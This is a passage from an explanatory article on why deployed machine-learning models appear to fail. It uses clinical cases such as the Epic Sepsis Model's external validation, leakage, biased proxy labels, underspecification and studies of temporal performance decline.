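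Their example is a model that predicts the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. To protect patients aged 50 or over in every racial group, they suggest setting α to the share of the smallest such group, about 5%. The result covers changes in the mix of the chosen attributes, but it offers no protection if the relation between inputs and dose changes or if the important attribute is missing from Z.

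### A sepsis model in use

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how hard it can be to diagnose a model's failure. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, built it to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

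Wong and colleagues measured the AUC of Epic's sepsis model, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

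Cai and colleagues cite this result as an example of poor performance on a new distribution. A different rate of sepsis can't fully explain it, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common each label is. Patients and medical practice in Michigan may well have differed from those in Epic's data. But Wong and colleagues also used a different definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before its onset. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80. A change in how the model was evaluated could therefore explain most of the gap without any shift.

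The timing matters because the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis, so the model can score well by relying on the doctor's suspicion. Kamran and colleagues re-examined Michigan data in 2024 and found that performance fell to about chance when they excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness. This is strong evidence that part of the problem was in the model's design and would also have existed at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

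A more obvious shift came with the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, the same hospital switched off the alerts because there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), attribute the extra alerts to changes in the patients. In another study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 24 hospitals in the first weeks of the pandemic, total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

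More sepsis alone could hardly produce such an increase in alerts. With a sensitivity of 33%, the model would flag only 33% of patients even if all of them had sepsis. If the share of patients flagged in Michigan had doubled from 18% to 36%, the scores of patients with or without sepsis would also have had to change. This argument is rough because the two studies counted alerts differently.

The increase in alerts doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because the count doesn't show how many alerts were wrong. Hospitals had postponed routine operations and were full of people with a severe infection, many of whom were in danger. The hospital still had good reason to stop alerts that its staff could not use. The poor AUC came from data collected before the pandemic, so the shift of 2020 cannot explain it.

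### Other faults that look like shift

Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested with information it won't have in use. The same patient may appear in both the training and test sets, or an input may record something that happens only after diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage that affected 294 papers in 17 fields. Leakage makes the test score too high from the start. One way to distinguish it from shift is to test the model on fresh data from the original source, with the leak removed. If the error is already high there, the new environment is not the main cause.

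Poor proxy labels can cause harm while the measured error stays low. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Selecting patients by health would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Monitoring the error in predicted costs could not have revealed this disparity, however many labels the hospital collected.

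Training runs can also produce models that do equally well on test data but perform differently once deployed. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting points. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images but varied much more on images with altered contrast or resolution. If two clues always occur together in the training data, a held-out test cannot show which one a model has learned. A shift then exposes the difference, but the developer might have avoided the failure by choosing another copy.

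Inputs may also change because of a software fault. If a laboratory starts to report blood sugar in different units, a detector will find a large shift, but the right response is to fix the conversion rather than retrain the model. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing both population changes and data faults on older, labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would help. Separating the two causes generally improved both estimates in their experiments, which used real datasets but simulated faults.

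A useful model can appear to fail. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital may count the alert as false. To judge the alert correctly, the hospital would need to know what would have happened without it, which is much the same problem as evaluating a treatment policy from old logs.

### How often models get worse

*Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela et al., 2022) reports the most quoted figure, that performance declined over time in 91% of cases. Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from four industries, including health care and finance, and tested them on later data.

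The 91% figure counts how often performance declined in the experiments, whether or not the decline was large enough to matter. It isn't an estimate of how many deployed models fail, because the experiments simulated deployment with old data, and the datasets were not a random sample of the uses of machine learning. The models also stayed fixed, whereas many companies retrain theirs.

Some aspects of a model's performance last longer than others. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, followed models for nine years on records from US veterans' hospitals. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital might not have noticed this if it only wanted to find its highest-risk patients, but it would have treated too many people if it treated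 everyone above a fixed risk.

More recent evidence from hospitals is still mostly retrospective. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri and colleagues used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study models that predict death in hospital. They found harmful shifts, including some between types of hospital, and retraining the models when shifts were detected improved predictions during the pandemic. The study shows that monitoring can help, but it does not estimate how many models in use need it.

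Recalls of medical devices are a poor measure of how often models degrade in use. Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accounted for 182 recalls, more than 40% of them in the first year after authorisation. Recalls include ordinary software faults, and a gradual loss of accuracy may never lead to one. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how developers and hospitals measure the performance of these devices in use and detect when it changes, which suggests that the agency did not already have reliable rates of degradation.
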